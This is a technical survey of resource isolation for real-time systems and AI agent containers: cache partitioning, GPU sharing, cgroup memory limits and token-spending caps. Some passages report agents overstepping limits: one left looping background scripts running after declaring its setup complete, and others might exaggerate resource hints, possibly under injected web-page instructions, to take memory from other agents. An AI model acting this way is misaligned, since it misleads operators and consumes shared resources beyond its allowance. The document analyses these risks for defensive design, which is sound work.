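Designers can stop one component from evicting another's cached data by dividing the cache between them. A cache consists of sets, and a line's address determines which set it belongs to. Each set has several slots, called ways, that hold one line each. Some chips let software reserve ways for particular cores. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) compares this method with page colouring, which divides the sets and needs no special cache hardware.

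Page colouring works because the operating system chooses where in physical memory each page goes. In a 1 MB cache with 16 ways, each way holds 64 KB, or 16 pages of 4 KB, so there are 16 groups of sets, called colours. All pages of one colour compete for the same sixteenth of the cache. If the planner gets only pages of four colours, it can use 256 KB of the cache and can't evict data from pages of other colours.

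A component confined to a quarter of the cache by page colouring can use only a quarter of the physical memory, which may be too little for a large network. Changing the division later means copying pages to new locations. Large pages of 2 MB, which speed up programs with a lot of data, contain every colour, so colouring can't confine them to part of the cache. Reserving cache ways avoids these problems, but the smallest share is a whole way, and a cache has only a few.

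Giving the planner a small share of the cache may not slow it much. If its weights are much larger than the cache and it reads them once per image, most of them would be evicted before the next image even if the planner had the whole cache. The collision check, which may use the same small map repeatedly, benefits more from protected cache space.

Dividing a cache's space doesn't divide its bandwidth, however. Caches have banks too, and *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) found that attackers on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a BeagleV Ahead severely slowed another program when they used the same cache bank, but didn't slow it when they used a different one. Components with separate cache space may therefore still need limits on how often they access the cache.

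### Limits built into processors

Newer processors can enforce some of these limits in hardware, which makes regular interrupts on the cores unnecessary. Arm's specification is Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). Each memory request carries a label that identifies its component or group. Caches and memory controllers can apply different limits to each label, such as a share of the cache or a minimum or maximum memory bandwidth.

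MPAM support has been slow to arrive. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) reported that no off-the-shelf platform offered it, and in March 2026 Sullivan and colleagues still described adoption as at an early stage. Chip makers also decide many of the details, as Zuepke and colleagues point out, so a configuration that protects the collision check on one chip may not protect it on another.

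Intel's server processors have offered bandwidth limits for longer, but Sullivan and colleagues cite tests in which even the strictest setting didn't isolate real-time programs well enough. Neither Intel's mechanism nor MPAM lets designers set limits for individual memory banks. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that chip makers could apply the existing limit to each bank separately, without changing how software sets it.

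### Why graphics processors are harder to share

Neural networks often run on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of a processor core. The program sends the GPU a series of kernels, which are small programs for steps such as a matrix multiplication. These kernels are unrelated to the operating-system kernel. Each consists of many thread blocks, which the GPU distributes over its processing units.

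In *Hummingbird*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured kernel running times from 5 µs to 7.49 ms for a language model with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. If the robot's collision check were a neural network on the same GPU as the planner, waiting for one of the longest kernels to finish could use up almost all of its 8 ms.

Nvidia's GPU scheduler is closed and largely undocumented, so researchers have to infer its rules from experiments. Programs on a GPU also compete for its cache and memory bandwidth. On many embedded boards, the GPU shares main memory with the processor cores, and counters inside the cores don't record the GPU's traffic. AXI-REALM, the hardware regulator that Benz presents, can limit that traffic.

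### Time slices

By default, programs from separate processes take turns on an Nvidia GPU. *Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an A100. One process ran matrix multiplications of 61 ms each, while another occasionally launched a tiny kernel. The tiny kernel took a median of 0.27 ms and at most 2.26 ms to finish, compared with 0.05 ms on an idle GPU. These times are far shorter than 61 ms, so the GPU must have interrupted the long kernels. With the longest time slices that Nvidia's tool offers, the maximum rose to 42.8 ms.

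Hu and colleagues write that Nvidia GPUs don't let users preempt a running kernel, which seems to contradict this result. The explanation is probably that the GPU switches between processes on its own schedule, but a program can't mark a particular request as urgent.

Equal turns can delay urgent work. When image-recognition requests with a 15 ms limit shared the GPU with a training job, only 64.9% finished in time, compared with 97.3% when they ran alone. Each request leaves the GPU idle for about a third of its running time, in short gaps between kernels. The training job always has work waiting, so it can take over in any of these gaps and keep the GPU for a full slice of about 2 ms.

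### Dividing the GPU

Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several processes run on a GPU at the same time and can limit each process to some of the processing units. The processes still share the cache and memory bandwidth. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) points out that MPS also doesn't isolate errors, so a fault in the planner could stop a critical network too. In the image-recognition test, no request finished in time under MPS, even when requests had a higher priority than the training job, because MPS couldn't remove training blocks that were already running. Green contexts, a newer feature, assign processing units more flexibly but don't divide the cache or memory bandwidth either.

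Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some Nvidia GPUs into as many as seven instances, each with its own processing units, cache and path to memory. This isolates programs much better, although *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that the instances still share the connection to the host computer. An instance must be idle before an operator can replace it with one of a different size. Like a dedicated processor core, an instance sits unused when its owner has no work for it.

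### Splitting, evicting and killing kernels

Even a long kernel usually consists of short blocks. Hu and colleagues found that 99.999% of the blocks in the AI programs they examined finished within 400 µs. Their system, Hummingbird, therefore launches a background kernel in pieces. For example, it might split a kernel with 4,096 blocks into four kernels of 1,024 blocks each, adding an offset to the block numbers so that each piece works on the right data. When urgent work arrives, Hummingbird stops launching new pieces, so the work waits only for the current piece to finish. The average delay was 139 µs. The share of urgent requests that met their targets was less than 1% lower than when they had the GPU to themselves.

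Splitting a kernel requires an intermediate form of its code, which Nvidia doesn't provide for some of its most widely used libraries. Hu and colleagues replaced most of those kernels with open-source equivalents. Hummingbird also leaves a kernel whole if its blocks have to wait for each other or if it is designed to run continuously. It would do the same with a faulty component's kernel that never ends, so splitting wouldn't contain that component.

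An earlier system, REEF, removes background kernels from the queue when urgent work arrives and relaunches them later. On an Nvidia GPU, the urgent work still has to wait for the running kernel to finish. In tests by Hu and colleagues, evicting and relaunching kernels wasted 23.4% of the background job's computation.

Some research systems can kill a running GPU kernel with an undocumented driver command. According to Hu and colleagues, this works only on certain GPU models, and the killed kernel can't resume where it stopped. Losing that work may be acceptable for a planner that would discard an old image anyway, but a long training step would have to start again.

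Another research system, GPreempt, modifies the driver so that urgent work can interrupt background work. When Khodabandehlou and colleagues reproduced one of its tests, GPreempt added 153 µs of delay per request, compared with 631 µs under ordinary time slicing. But few operators want to maintain a modified driver, and each new driver version could break the modification.

### Controlling what the GPU has to do

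Berth, a system by Khodabandehlou and colleagues, needs no modified driver because it uses the GPU's own time slices. A small library in each program holds back new background kernels while an urgent request is running. At other times, it launches one only if no more than 1 ms of background work is already waiting. Berth also shortens the background job's slices from about 2 ms to 0.5 ms, in case a long kernel is already running when a request arrives.

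The extra delay for a request is at most

min(*f* + *k*, *n s*) + *n c*

where *f* is the 1 ms limit on waiting work, *k* the longest background kernel, *n* the number of turns the background job gets during the request, *s* the length of a slice and *c* the cost of a switch, about 0.2 ms. With a 62.8 ms kernel and four turns, the delay is at most 2.8 ms. With normal slices it could be 9 ms.

Khodabandehlou and colleagues compared Berth with 13 alternatives in 31 scenarios. The urgent programs met their time limits for 97.9% of requests when they had the GPU to themselves. The table shows some results with a background job running.

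| Method | Requests on time | Background speed compared with running alone |
|---|---|---|
| Berth | 95.8% | 48% |
| MIG | 88.4% | 14% |
| MPS with limits on processing units | 86.9% | 16% |
| XSched (holds back individual commands) | 71.3% | 42% |
| Time slicing | 48.9% | 51% |
| MPS | 3.8% | 84% |

Scenarios that a method couldn't run counted as zero, which lowered XSched's result. In the 27 scenarios XSched could run, 81.9% of requests were on time.

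Berth's results are good for a cloud service but don't amount to a guarantee for a robot. In the worst scenario, the slowest 1% of one program's requests took at least five times as long as allowed. The formula depends on a recorded profile of the background job, and Berth treats any kernel missing from that profile as taking no time. The library runs inside the program it restricts, so a malicious component might be able to bypass it. Berth also groups the urgent programs under MPS, so a fault in one can affect the others.

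### An accelerator that can't interrupt its tasks

Some accelerators cannot preempt a running task. AMD's Versal chips contain an array of small processors, called AI Engine tiles, that run each task to completion. Developers normally assign tasks to tiles before the system starts. The chip can reload part of the array during operation, but this can take more than 35 ms and affects whole columns of tiles.

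Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines*, change modes without interrupting or reloading anything. They load several tasks onto each tile in advance, and a separate dispatcher tile assigns tasks to tiles. In the smallest version, one tile runs only critical tasks, another runs only less critical tasks, and a shared tile can run both but normally runs less critical ones. If a waiting critical task would otherwise start too late, the dispatcher reserves the shared tile for critical work.

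The latest safe moment for this switch, measured from the task's arrival, is the task's deadline minus its worst-case execution time and the time the switch takes. Checking for work, copying data and starting the task take about 0.1 ms. The shared tile may have just started a less critical task, so the calculation has to include the full length of such a task.

Sprave and colleagues tested this with two critical particle filters, which estimate a vehicle's position, and a less critical radar calculation. Each filter runs every 45 ms and normally needs up to 15 ms, but may need 25 ms. The radar calculation takes 0.1 ms, so the whole switch takes 0.2 ms, and the dispatcher must act within 19.8 ms of a filter job arriving. If both filters arrive together and the first finishes within 15 ms, the second can use the same tile. If the first needs 25 ms, the second moves to the shared tile and still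 finishes within 45 ms.

In a nine-second comparison, one filter job in five was assumed to exceed its normal time. The chip met all critical deadlines, and its tiles were idle 65.5% less than with a fixed assignment that gave each filter its own tile. While both filters stayed within their normal times, the chip completed twice as many radar calculations. The switch took less than 0.8% of a filter's worst-case time.

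This works well because the radar calculation is short. If the shared tile ran a planner that took 9 ms per job, the dispatcher would have to act 10.9 ms after a filter job arrived. A normal filter job might still be running then, so the system could change mode in almost every period.

The worst-case times are another weak point. Sprave and colleagues measured 1,000 jobs of each task. The filter's longest run took 24.79 ms, and they set its limit at 25 ms, a margin of less than 1%. The design also has no way to stop a less critical task that takes longer than expected. If one got stuck on the shared tile, the dispatcher could reserve that tile for the second filter but couldn't start the filter there.

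## Operating-system limits on containers that run AI agents

Agents in containers compete mainly for memory, and the usual tool for limiting them is the Linux control group, or cgroup. Cgroups can keep one agent from taking down the host, but they don't guarantee that agents will meet deadlines.

### Groups within groups

Cgroups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one of them. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official description of cgroups, states that a new process starts in the same cgroup as the process that launched it. An agent therefore can't get around its limits by spreading its work across new processes, even if it launches a compiler that launches twenty other programs.

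Operators create a group by making a directory and set its limits by writing numbers into files in that directory. Each limit covers the group and everything below it. If a customer's group may use 16 GB, four agents inside it with limits of 8 GB each still can't use more than 16 GB in total. An operator can also let a container manage groups of its own, so that it can divide its share but can't enlarge it or move processes out.

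The file cpu.max holds a processor-time quota and the period it applies to, both in microseconds. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can manage changing workloads, set its containers' quota to 400,000 per period of 100,000, equivalent to four cores. On a host with at least 16 cores, a program with 16 busy threads would use up that quota in 25 ms and then be paused for the remaining 75 ms. In AWS's *Limiting process resource usage in AL2027 using systemd*, a stress test limited to 10% of one core ran for 10 seconds and used 1.02 seconds of processor time.

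The cpu.max setting caps a group's processor time but does not reserve any. The caps on a host can add up to more than its processors can supply, in which case the cpu.weight setting determines how the groups share the time. The cap has no effect on tasks that run under SCHED_DEADLINE.

The file pids.max limits how many processes and threads a group can have at once. When the group reaches the limit, attempts to start another fail. Without this limit, a script that keeps launching copies of itself could leave the host unable to start any new program.

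### Slowing down or killing

Memory needs different treatment from processor time because a paused program still occupies memory. Cgroups have two main memory limits with very different consequences.

When a group's memory use passes memory.high, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory from them, for example by dropping cached file data or swapping other data to disk. The kernel never kills a process for passing this limit, and in extreme cases memory use can keep rising.

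The memory.max setting is a hard limit on a control group's memory use. If a group reaches the limit and the kernel can't reclaim enough memory, the out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process in that group, not one outside it. AWS demonstrates this with a cache server limited to 32 MB. The server worked normally while it held about 18 MB. When a script tried to store more than the limit allowed, the kernel killed the server, and the rest of the system kept running.

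By default, the OOM killer may end one process and leave the others in the group running. A test program might then wait for a helper process that no longer exists. If memory.oom.group is set, the kernel kills either the whole group or nothing. That suits a single tool call, but if the agent is in the same group, the kernel kills it too.

Heo recommends memory.high as the main control, together with a program that monitors the group and either gives it more memory or ends it. Without such a program, an agent that needs more than its limit may run very slowly for hours. Operators can also freeze a group, which stops its processes but doesn't free their memory. They can also protect a group with memory.low, so that the kernel reclaims memory from unprotected groups first.

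A configured limit doesn't always take effect. The containers in *AOS-Bench* had a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, but the sandbox didn't enforce it, so measured use could exceed it. Operators can test a limit by running a program that deliberately tries to exceed it.

### Pressure signals and user-space killers

The amount of memory a group uses doesn't show whether it needs more. A program that saves network data to a file may fill all available memory with cached data, yet run just as well with little memory. Linux therefore also reports pressure stall information (PSI), which measures the time processes lose waiting for memory, processor time or disk access.

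Programs such as systemd-oomd and Meta's oomd monitor these figures. When the pressure exceeds a threshold, they kill a group or move data to disk, ideally before the kernel's own OOM killer acts. Engineers call them user-space killers because they run as ordinary programs outside the kernel.

Zheng and colleagues consider user-space killers too slow for agents. A killer needs tens of milliseconds to react, and an agent's memory use can grow by 3 GB per second, so it could take another 150 MB within 50 ms, which matters on a host that is almost full. But the bursts they measured lasted 1 to 2 seconds, so on a host with a few gigabytes to spare, the killer would usually have time to act. On any host, PSI describes a whole container and doesn't identify the tool call that caused the shortage.

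### Memory use of coding agents

Zheng and colleagues measured the coding agent Claude Code on 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on their own machine, and on 33 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a cloud model. The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Tool calls caused nearly all of the remaining memory use, including 98.5% of the bursts.

Peak memory use was up to 15.4 times the average, compared with 1.5 to 3 times in earlier studies of cloud workloads. However, the team sampled memory use only once per second, so a burst of 1 to 2 seconds appears in only one or two samples, and the true peaks may have been higher.

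The bursts were hard to predict. Peak memory differed by a factor of 13.7 between types of shell command, since a test suite needs far more than a command that lists changed files. One task took 1.8 times as long in some runs as in others. The length of the model's output was almost unrelated to peak memory (correlation −0.14), so a limit on tokens wouldn't limit memory. In 85% to 97% of tasks, the agent also retried several times in a row, and memory from earlier attempts could accumulate.

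### A limit at the peak or at the average

These figures make it difficult to choose a fixed limit. The agent with the most extreme ratio in the measurements peaks at 4 GB but uses 260 MB on average. If a 128 GB host guarantees each such agent its peak, it can fit 32 of them, but together they use about 8 GB on average, so more than 90% of the memory is idle. With a hard limit at the average, 492 agents would fit, but the kernel would kill each one at its first large burst.

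Operators can instead give each agent a high memory limit and accept more agents than the host could serve if they all peaked together. Suppose 100 agents each hold 0.2 GB and spend 5% of their time in bursts that add 3.8 GB. The host has room for 28 bursts at once, and on average 5 happen at the same time. The host will almost never run out of memory if the bursts are independent, but it will run out immediately if all 100 agents start the same test suite together.

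DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, overcommits memory on a large scale to train and test its agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes clusters of about 160 machines, with each cluster running up to 380,000 sandboxes (isolated environments for agents) at once. One machine can hold up to 3,200 containers, which leaves about 490 MB for each. The paper's sample code requests a limit of 4,096 MB. If all 3,200 containers had that limit, the limits would add up to about eight times the machine's memory.

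Containers also share one kernel, and cgroups don't divide its internal locks between them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a model report, mentions having to balance memory overcommitment against competition for these locks. This competition therefore limits how many containers a machine can run, even if memory is plentiful.

### A separate group for each tool call

Zheng and colleagues built AgentCgroup, which sets limits for individual tool calls. A wrapper intercepts each shell command and puts it into a temporary control group below the agent's own. When the command ends, the wrapper records its duration and peak memory and removes the group. A test suite that needs too much memory can then fail without killing the agent that started it.

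Heo advises against frequently moving processes between groups, partly because memory a process has already used still counts toward the old group's usage. This is probably a minor problem here, because the wrapper moves each process only once, before it has used much memory. Tools that don't start through the shell are subject only to the agent's overall limit.

To react quickly, AgentCgroup makes its decisions inside the kernel with eBPF, which loads small programs into Linux after the kernel has checked that they are safe. If a tool call exceeds its memory limit, AgentCgroup first delays the call's requests for more memory, then freezes the call if necessary, and kills it only as a last resort.

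The agent can help by declaring its resource needs. Before running a test suite, for example, it can attach the hint "memory:high", and the wrapper raises memory.high for that call. If the call fails anyway, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the error output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The agent might then run one test file at a time, whereas an ordinary program would usually repeat the same command or give up.

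### The replay test

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentCgroup by replaying the recorded memory use of three agent sessions with only 1,100 MB available. One high-priority session peaked at 421 MB, and two low-priority sessions peaked at 406 MB each. The kernel killed one low-priority process when the sessions were not isolated, but all three sessions finished under AgentCgroup, which delayed memory requests from the low-priority sessions 239 times. The high-priority session took 2.8% longer.

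In another test, the sessions had 1,300 MB of memory, slightly more than their combined peak use. AgentCgroup reduced the high-priority session's 95th-percentile wait for memory by 29%, from 71 to 50 ms.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The replay ran at 50 times normal speed, so a two-second burst took 40 ms. The replay also needed a patched kernel, because the Linux developers were still reviewing the memory hooks that AgentCgroup uses. All the recordings came from one agent framework and one set of tasks. A recording can't respond to advice, so the test could not show whether hints and feedback help.

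The memory shortage was also mild. The high-priority session and one of the others needed at most 827 MB together, so the host could always make room by holding back the third session until another finished.

### When throttled agents hold on to memory

AgentCgroup performed much worse on a more crowded host. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) started 72 agent runs within 10 seconds on a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. AgentCgroup took 293.4 minutes to complete a set of scientific data-analysis tasks. Without any control, the same tasks took 43.4 minutes, even though many runs failed and had to restart. On software-engineering tasks, AgentCgroup took 120.6 minutes.

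A likely reason is that throttling doesn't free memory. If several agents stop halfway through their work, each keeps the memory it already has, and none can get enough to finish. The test also had swapping turned off, so the kernel couldn't move their data to disk.

TenonAgent, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, completed the two workloads in 7.9 and 21.3 minutes. When memory is short, it removes the sandboxes of agents that are waiting for the model and rebuilds them later. It does this only if the agent has saved everything it needs in files and doesn't depend on a running process.

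It also predicts how much memory each action will need and starts the action only if there is room. The amount it sets aside is

(1 − *α*) × predicted average + *α* × predicted peak

where *α* is the amount already set aside for running actions divided by a fixed threshold, up to a maximum of 1. With a threshold of 6 GB and 3 GB already set aside, *α* is 0.5. An action with a predicted average of 0.4 GB and a predicted peak of 2 GB then counts as 1.2 GB. The system is therefore generous on an empty host and becomes more cautious as the host fills up.

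If the predictions are too low, a kernel scheduler withholds processor time from sandboxes whose memory use is growing. In the most severe shortage, it lets only one grow at a time. All tasks succeeded in bursts of work whose memory peaks added up to 8.6 times the host's memory.

Zhang and colleagues were comparing AgentCgroup with their own competing system, and it might have done better with other settings, but the gap is too large to ignore. On a host this full, operators need a way to reclaim memory as well as slow the growth in its use.

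### Delaying a tool call before it starts

Throttling can also change an agent's results. Some agents improve software by measuring how fast different versions run. If the host slows down the faster version during a test because other agents are busy, the agent may reject it.

*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up algorithms, by scoring the same finished programs under different conditions. When the host accepted too many agents without further control, the scores differed by an average of 77% from those in a run on reserved resources. Two runs on reserved resources differed by only 1%.

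They also measured the share of tool calls that took less than 10% longer than on a host with reserved resources. Without its separate groups for tool calls, AgentCgroup kept between 52% and 84% of calls within that limit, depending on the workload. The host completed about as many calls per hour as with plain overcommitment, so this version of AgentCgroup offered little benefit.

The TideSand system doesn't start a tool call until the host has capacity for it. Until then, a program between the agent and the language model holds back any response that contains a shell command. The delay looks to the agent like a slow model. Once the command starts, it runs at nearly full speed.

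TideSand releases a command if the expected processor use stays below 70% of the host's capacity. In the experiments, agents had 56 cores, so the threshold was 39.2 cores. If running commands use 30 cores and newly released ones will probably need 3 more, a command that needs 8 has to wait, but one that needs 4 can start. TideSand estimates how many cores a command needs from the agent's last three heavy calls. A similar rule covers memory traffic.

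With this method, the AlgoTune scores changed by only 4% on average. The host completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as it did when every agent had a full reservation. Making an agent wait before a command usually does little harm, so delaying the start seems better than slowing down work in progress. Cgroup limits are still necessary, because a command can use far more resources than earlier commands did.

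### Can the system trust an agent's hints?

An agent may misjudge its needs because the model lacks information about how much memory a program will use. If the estimate is too low, the command slows down or fails, and the agent can use the feedback message to correct the estimate. AgentCgroup has no similar correction for estimates that are too high. An agent that labels every command "memory:high" faces no penalty, and malicious instructions on a web page could cause it to do so.

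The damage a false hint can do depends on what the hint controls. If it only divides an agent's own allowance between its tool calls, the parent group's limit still caps the agent's total. In the version of AgentCgroup that Li and colleagues tested, hints also influenced which sandboxes the system protected when memory ran short, so an agent could gain memory at the expense of others by exaggerating its needs. Operators would be safer setting the priorities between agents themselves and using hints only within each agent's limit. They could also compare hints with the peaks that the wrapper records, and ignore hints from agents that regularly ask for too much.

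Predictions of memory use can replace hints. Zhang and colleagues' model used the content of each action and the agent's earlier memory use to identify 83% of the actions that needed more than 1 GiB. Of the actions it flagged, 77% did need that much. Because the model's input includes the agent's prompts and commands, a hostile agent might be able to disguise a memory-heavy command as a light one.

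For some tools, software can calculate an upper bound on memory use before the tool runs. *SkillEffect* (2026) did this for programs that read five types of data file, then ran them in cgroups limited to 128 MiB. All 15 runs stayed within their calculated bounds of about 80 MiB. Four of the five programs used less than 15 MiB, far below their bounds. For spreadsheets, the check roughly doubled the work of reading the file. Calculating a bound for an arbitrary shell command written by an agent would be much harder.

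DeepSeek's platform is designed on the assumption that agents are untrustworthy. An agent with the necessary permission can create projects and assign resources to them, but Huang and colleagues prevent these projects from exceeding the parent project's quota. During training, the platform also reports when an agent crashes its environment, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts that run as a failure. This discourages the model from exceeding its limits, although an agent that follows an attacker's instructions may still try to.

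## Token, call and spending limits for AI agents

An agent can stay within its memory and processor limits and still cost far too much. Its language model usually runs on a provider's servers, and the provider charges for every call. A retry loop can fill a container's memory, and each attempt also adds a charge. Operators therefore limit the tokens, calls and money an agent may use over a whole task or session.

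### What the limits count

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a contract that can set separate budgets for an agent's tokens, model calls, rounds of work, web searches, elapsed time and money. For example, an agent might get 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 rounds and $5.00. The contract ends as soon as any of these runs out.

Several limits are useful because each one misses some failures. A token limit doesn't stop an agent that waits forever for a program to finish. A time limit might, but Ye and Tan check elapsed time only before each action, so a command that never returns needs its own timeout.

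Many agent frameworks already limit the number of rounds, but this is a poor substitute for a spending limit because each model call normally sends the whole conversation again. Suppose the first call sends 2,000 tokens and each later call sends 2,000 more than the one before. Ten calls then send 110,000 tokens in total, and 100 calls send 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. Discounts for repeated text make the difference in price smaller. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that the agent program OpenClaw also reloads configuration files and stored memory for each conversation, and warns that costs can exceed a budget by several orders of magnitude within hours.

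Operators can also tell the model how much of its budget is left, so it can work more economically. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement, because models often exceed a tight budget even when told what it is. As with output length, only software outside the model can reliably enforce a limit.

### Loops that nothing stops

A framework's limit on rounds doesn't stop a loop that runs outside the code it counts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions kept calling a model until a reply contained no tool request, and nothing else could end the loop. After each request for a web search, the function added messages to the conversation and sent the longer conversation back to the model. The loop was inside the code for a single model call, so a framework that counted rounds would have counted all of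 it as one step.

Hou and colleagues built a program that searches source code for such loops without running it. In 6,549 repositories of agent software, it flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects (0.7% of the repositories). The confirmed loops lack an effective limit, but they may never have been triggered. The search could have missed others, particularly loops in which the agent keeps working but makes no progress.

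An agent can also end its turn normally but leave a loop running. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent with a monitoring task started two background scripts that looped endlessly, declared the setup complete and ended its turn. A limit on model calls has no effect on such scripts unless they call the model, so the operator also needs process limits and a way to end whatever the agent leaves running. In a false alarm from the same paper, two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation and their owner shut one down, but a user had been prompting them to continue every few messages.

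The best-known story of a runaway loop is hard to verify. Ye and Tan open their paper with a case in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the company as GetOnStack. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a first-person account reposted by Data Party THU, puts the cost at $127 in the first week and $18,400 in the fourth.

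These figures leave $28,473 for the second and third weeks. If costs rose every week, the second week must have cost more than $10,000. But an eleven-day loop that ended with the fourth week would have started in the third, so either something else was also expensive or the published figures are imprecise. The figures appear to come from the company, which later developed a product for such problems, so the amount is best treated as unconfirmed. The loop is still plausible, and even a generous weekly cap would have stopped it much earlier.

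### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) provides better-documented cases, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks and related projects. Khan kept 110 reports from 2023 to 2026 and counted 63 of them as confirmed overruns. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for such a control and 5 are borderline. One user of the coding agent Claude Code reported spending $235 in four days. The largest reported loss was about $2,150.

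A second person independently labelled the reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests. The two labellers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But Khan put together the group of 63 separately from these labels, so the agreement doesn't directly confirm that number.

Khan also sorted the reports by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports, followed by poor cost tracking with 22. Eleven involved agents that passed work to other agents. These counts are approximate because the two raters agreed much less about causes (kappa 0.44), partly because many incidents have more than one cause.

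The catalogue shows that overruns keep happening in many separate projects, but not how common they are. Khan chose projects that either offered a cost limit or already had a report of excessive spending, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Closed products are missing, and nobody knows how many agent runs went well. In a separate sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without those criteria, 12 had relevant reports. The problem is therefore less likely to be confined to the original selection, but 12 out of 20 isn't a failure rate, and only one person classified those reports.

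Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. This is to be expected because the cases come from bug reports, and people seldom report overruns that were prevented.

### Counting after each call

The simplest way to enforce a spending limit is to add up the cost after each model call and refuse further calls once the total reaches the limit. But providers report the final token count only when a call is over, so this method can't stop a single expensive call. If an agent has spent $4.99 of $5.00 and its next call costs $0.36, the total rises to $5.35. If ten such calls start at the same time, the total can reach $8.59.

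A single agent never exceeds its budget by more than the cost of one call. This is acceptable if every call is small compared with the budget, but some aren't. Khan's catalogue includes a single call that used up to 2 million tokens. At $3 per million, that call could cost $6, more than the entire budget in this example.

Ye and Tan saw the same effect in a test with research agents. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time their monitor stopped it. They present this as evidence that enforcement works. The monitor did prevent further calls, but only after the agent had exceeded its budget by 40%.

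Khan compared several ways to keep an agent within a 2-cent cap when it kept retrying a failed step. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's own program, which reserves money before each call, never did. The runs were almost identical because Khan turned off the random variation in the model's output, so they amount to little more than one observation per method. But Khan's program also stayed within its cap in 160 runs with more varied settings.

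The comparison was somewhat biased against the step limits, because nobody had set them to match a 2-cent budget. A lower limit might have kept this agent within budget, but it would need adjusting for every model and task.

### Reserving the cost before each call

Reservation checks the highest possible cost of a call before sending it, much as admission control checks a new task's processor budget. It works in four steps:

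1. The system estimates the most that the call could cost.
2. If that amount fits into the remaining budget, the system deducts it. Otherwise it refuses the call.
3. The system sends the call to the provider.
4. When the call ends, the system replaces the estimate with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget.

The estimate is

*r* = *N*in *p*in + *N*max *p*out

where *N*in is the largest number of input tokens the provider might charge for, *N*max is the limit on output tokens, and *p*in and *p*out are the prices per token. Suppose input costs $3 and output $15 per million tokens. A call with 40,000 input tokens and at most 16,000 output tokens can then cost up to $0.12 + $0.24 = $0.36.

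Suppose two agents share a cap of $5.00 and have already spent $4.60. Each wants to make a call that could cost $0.36. If both read the balance before either deducts anything, both find $0.40 available and go ahead. Spending can then reach $5.32.

To prevent this, the check and the deduction have to be atomic, so that no other agent can use the balance between the two steps. One agent then reserves $0.36, the available balance falls to $0.04, and the system refuses the other agent's call. A simple way to make the steps atomic is a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. The agent should release the lock as soon as it has made the reservation, so that agents can still call the model in parallel.

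If the call costs only $0.15, the system returns $0.21 and the available balance rises to $0.25. The other agent still can't make its original call, but it can try again with a lower output limit. Its input costs $0.12, which leaves enough for about 8,600 output tokens.

A crash can leave it unclear whether a call ran. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that saves each reservation permanently before it sends the call. If the software can show that the call never started, it releases the money. If the call may have reached the provider and the result is unknown, it charges the full reservation. In the example, a crash could therefore use up $0.36 of the agents' budget for a call that never ran. Releasing the money in uncertain cases would be worse, because an agent that kept crashing could spend without limit.

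### When the estimate is too low

A reservation protects the budget only if the call can't cost more than the estimate. This is hard to guarantee with reasoning models because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens. Khan reports that there can be 5 to 50 times as many of these as visible tokens, and that the usual output limit doesn't cap them. Providers define output limits differently, so operators should check whether theirs includes reasoning tokens.

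Suppose a model gets 40,000 input tokens and may write 2,000 visible output tokens. At the prices above, the system reserves $0.15. If the model also writes 40,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the call costs another $0.60, or $0.75 in total. A slowdown attack such as OverThink could cause this increase. Some providers let customers limit reasoning tokens separately. Khan recommends using that limit first and including it in the reservation.

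Refunds are another weak point because they depend on the provider's usage report. Khan cites four reports of missing or incorrect usage data in one framework. The final count may also never arrive if a user cancels a streamed reply.

Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that underreported usage. When it reported half of the true cost, 666 sessions exceeded their cap. When it reported a fifth, all of the sessions exceeded their cap, by an average of 138% of the cap. Correcting the balance against the actual bill after every three calls reduced this average to 23%, although 593 sessions still exceeded the cap. In practice, billing data may not be available that quickly.

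An operator who doesn't trust the usage reports can choose not to give refunds. Total spending then stays within the cap as long as no estimate is below the actual cost. But if the estimates are six times the actual cost, a $5.00 budget pays for only about $0.83 of work.

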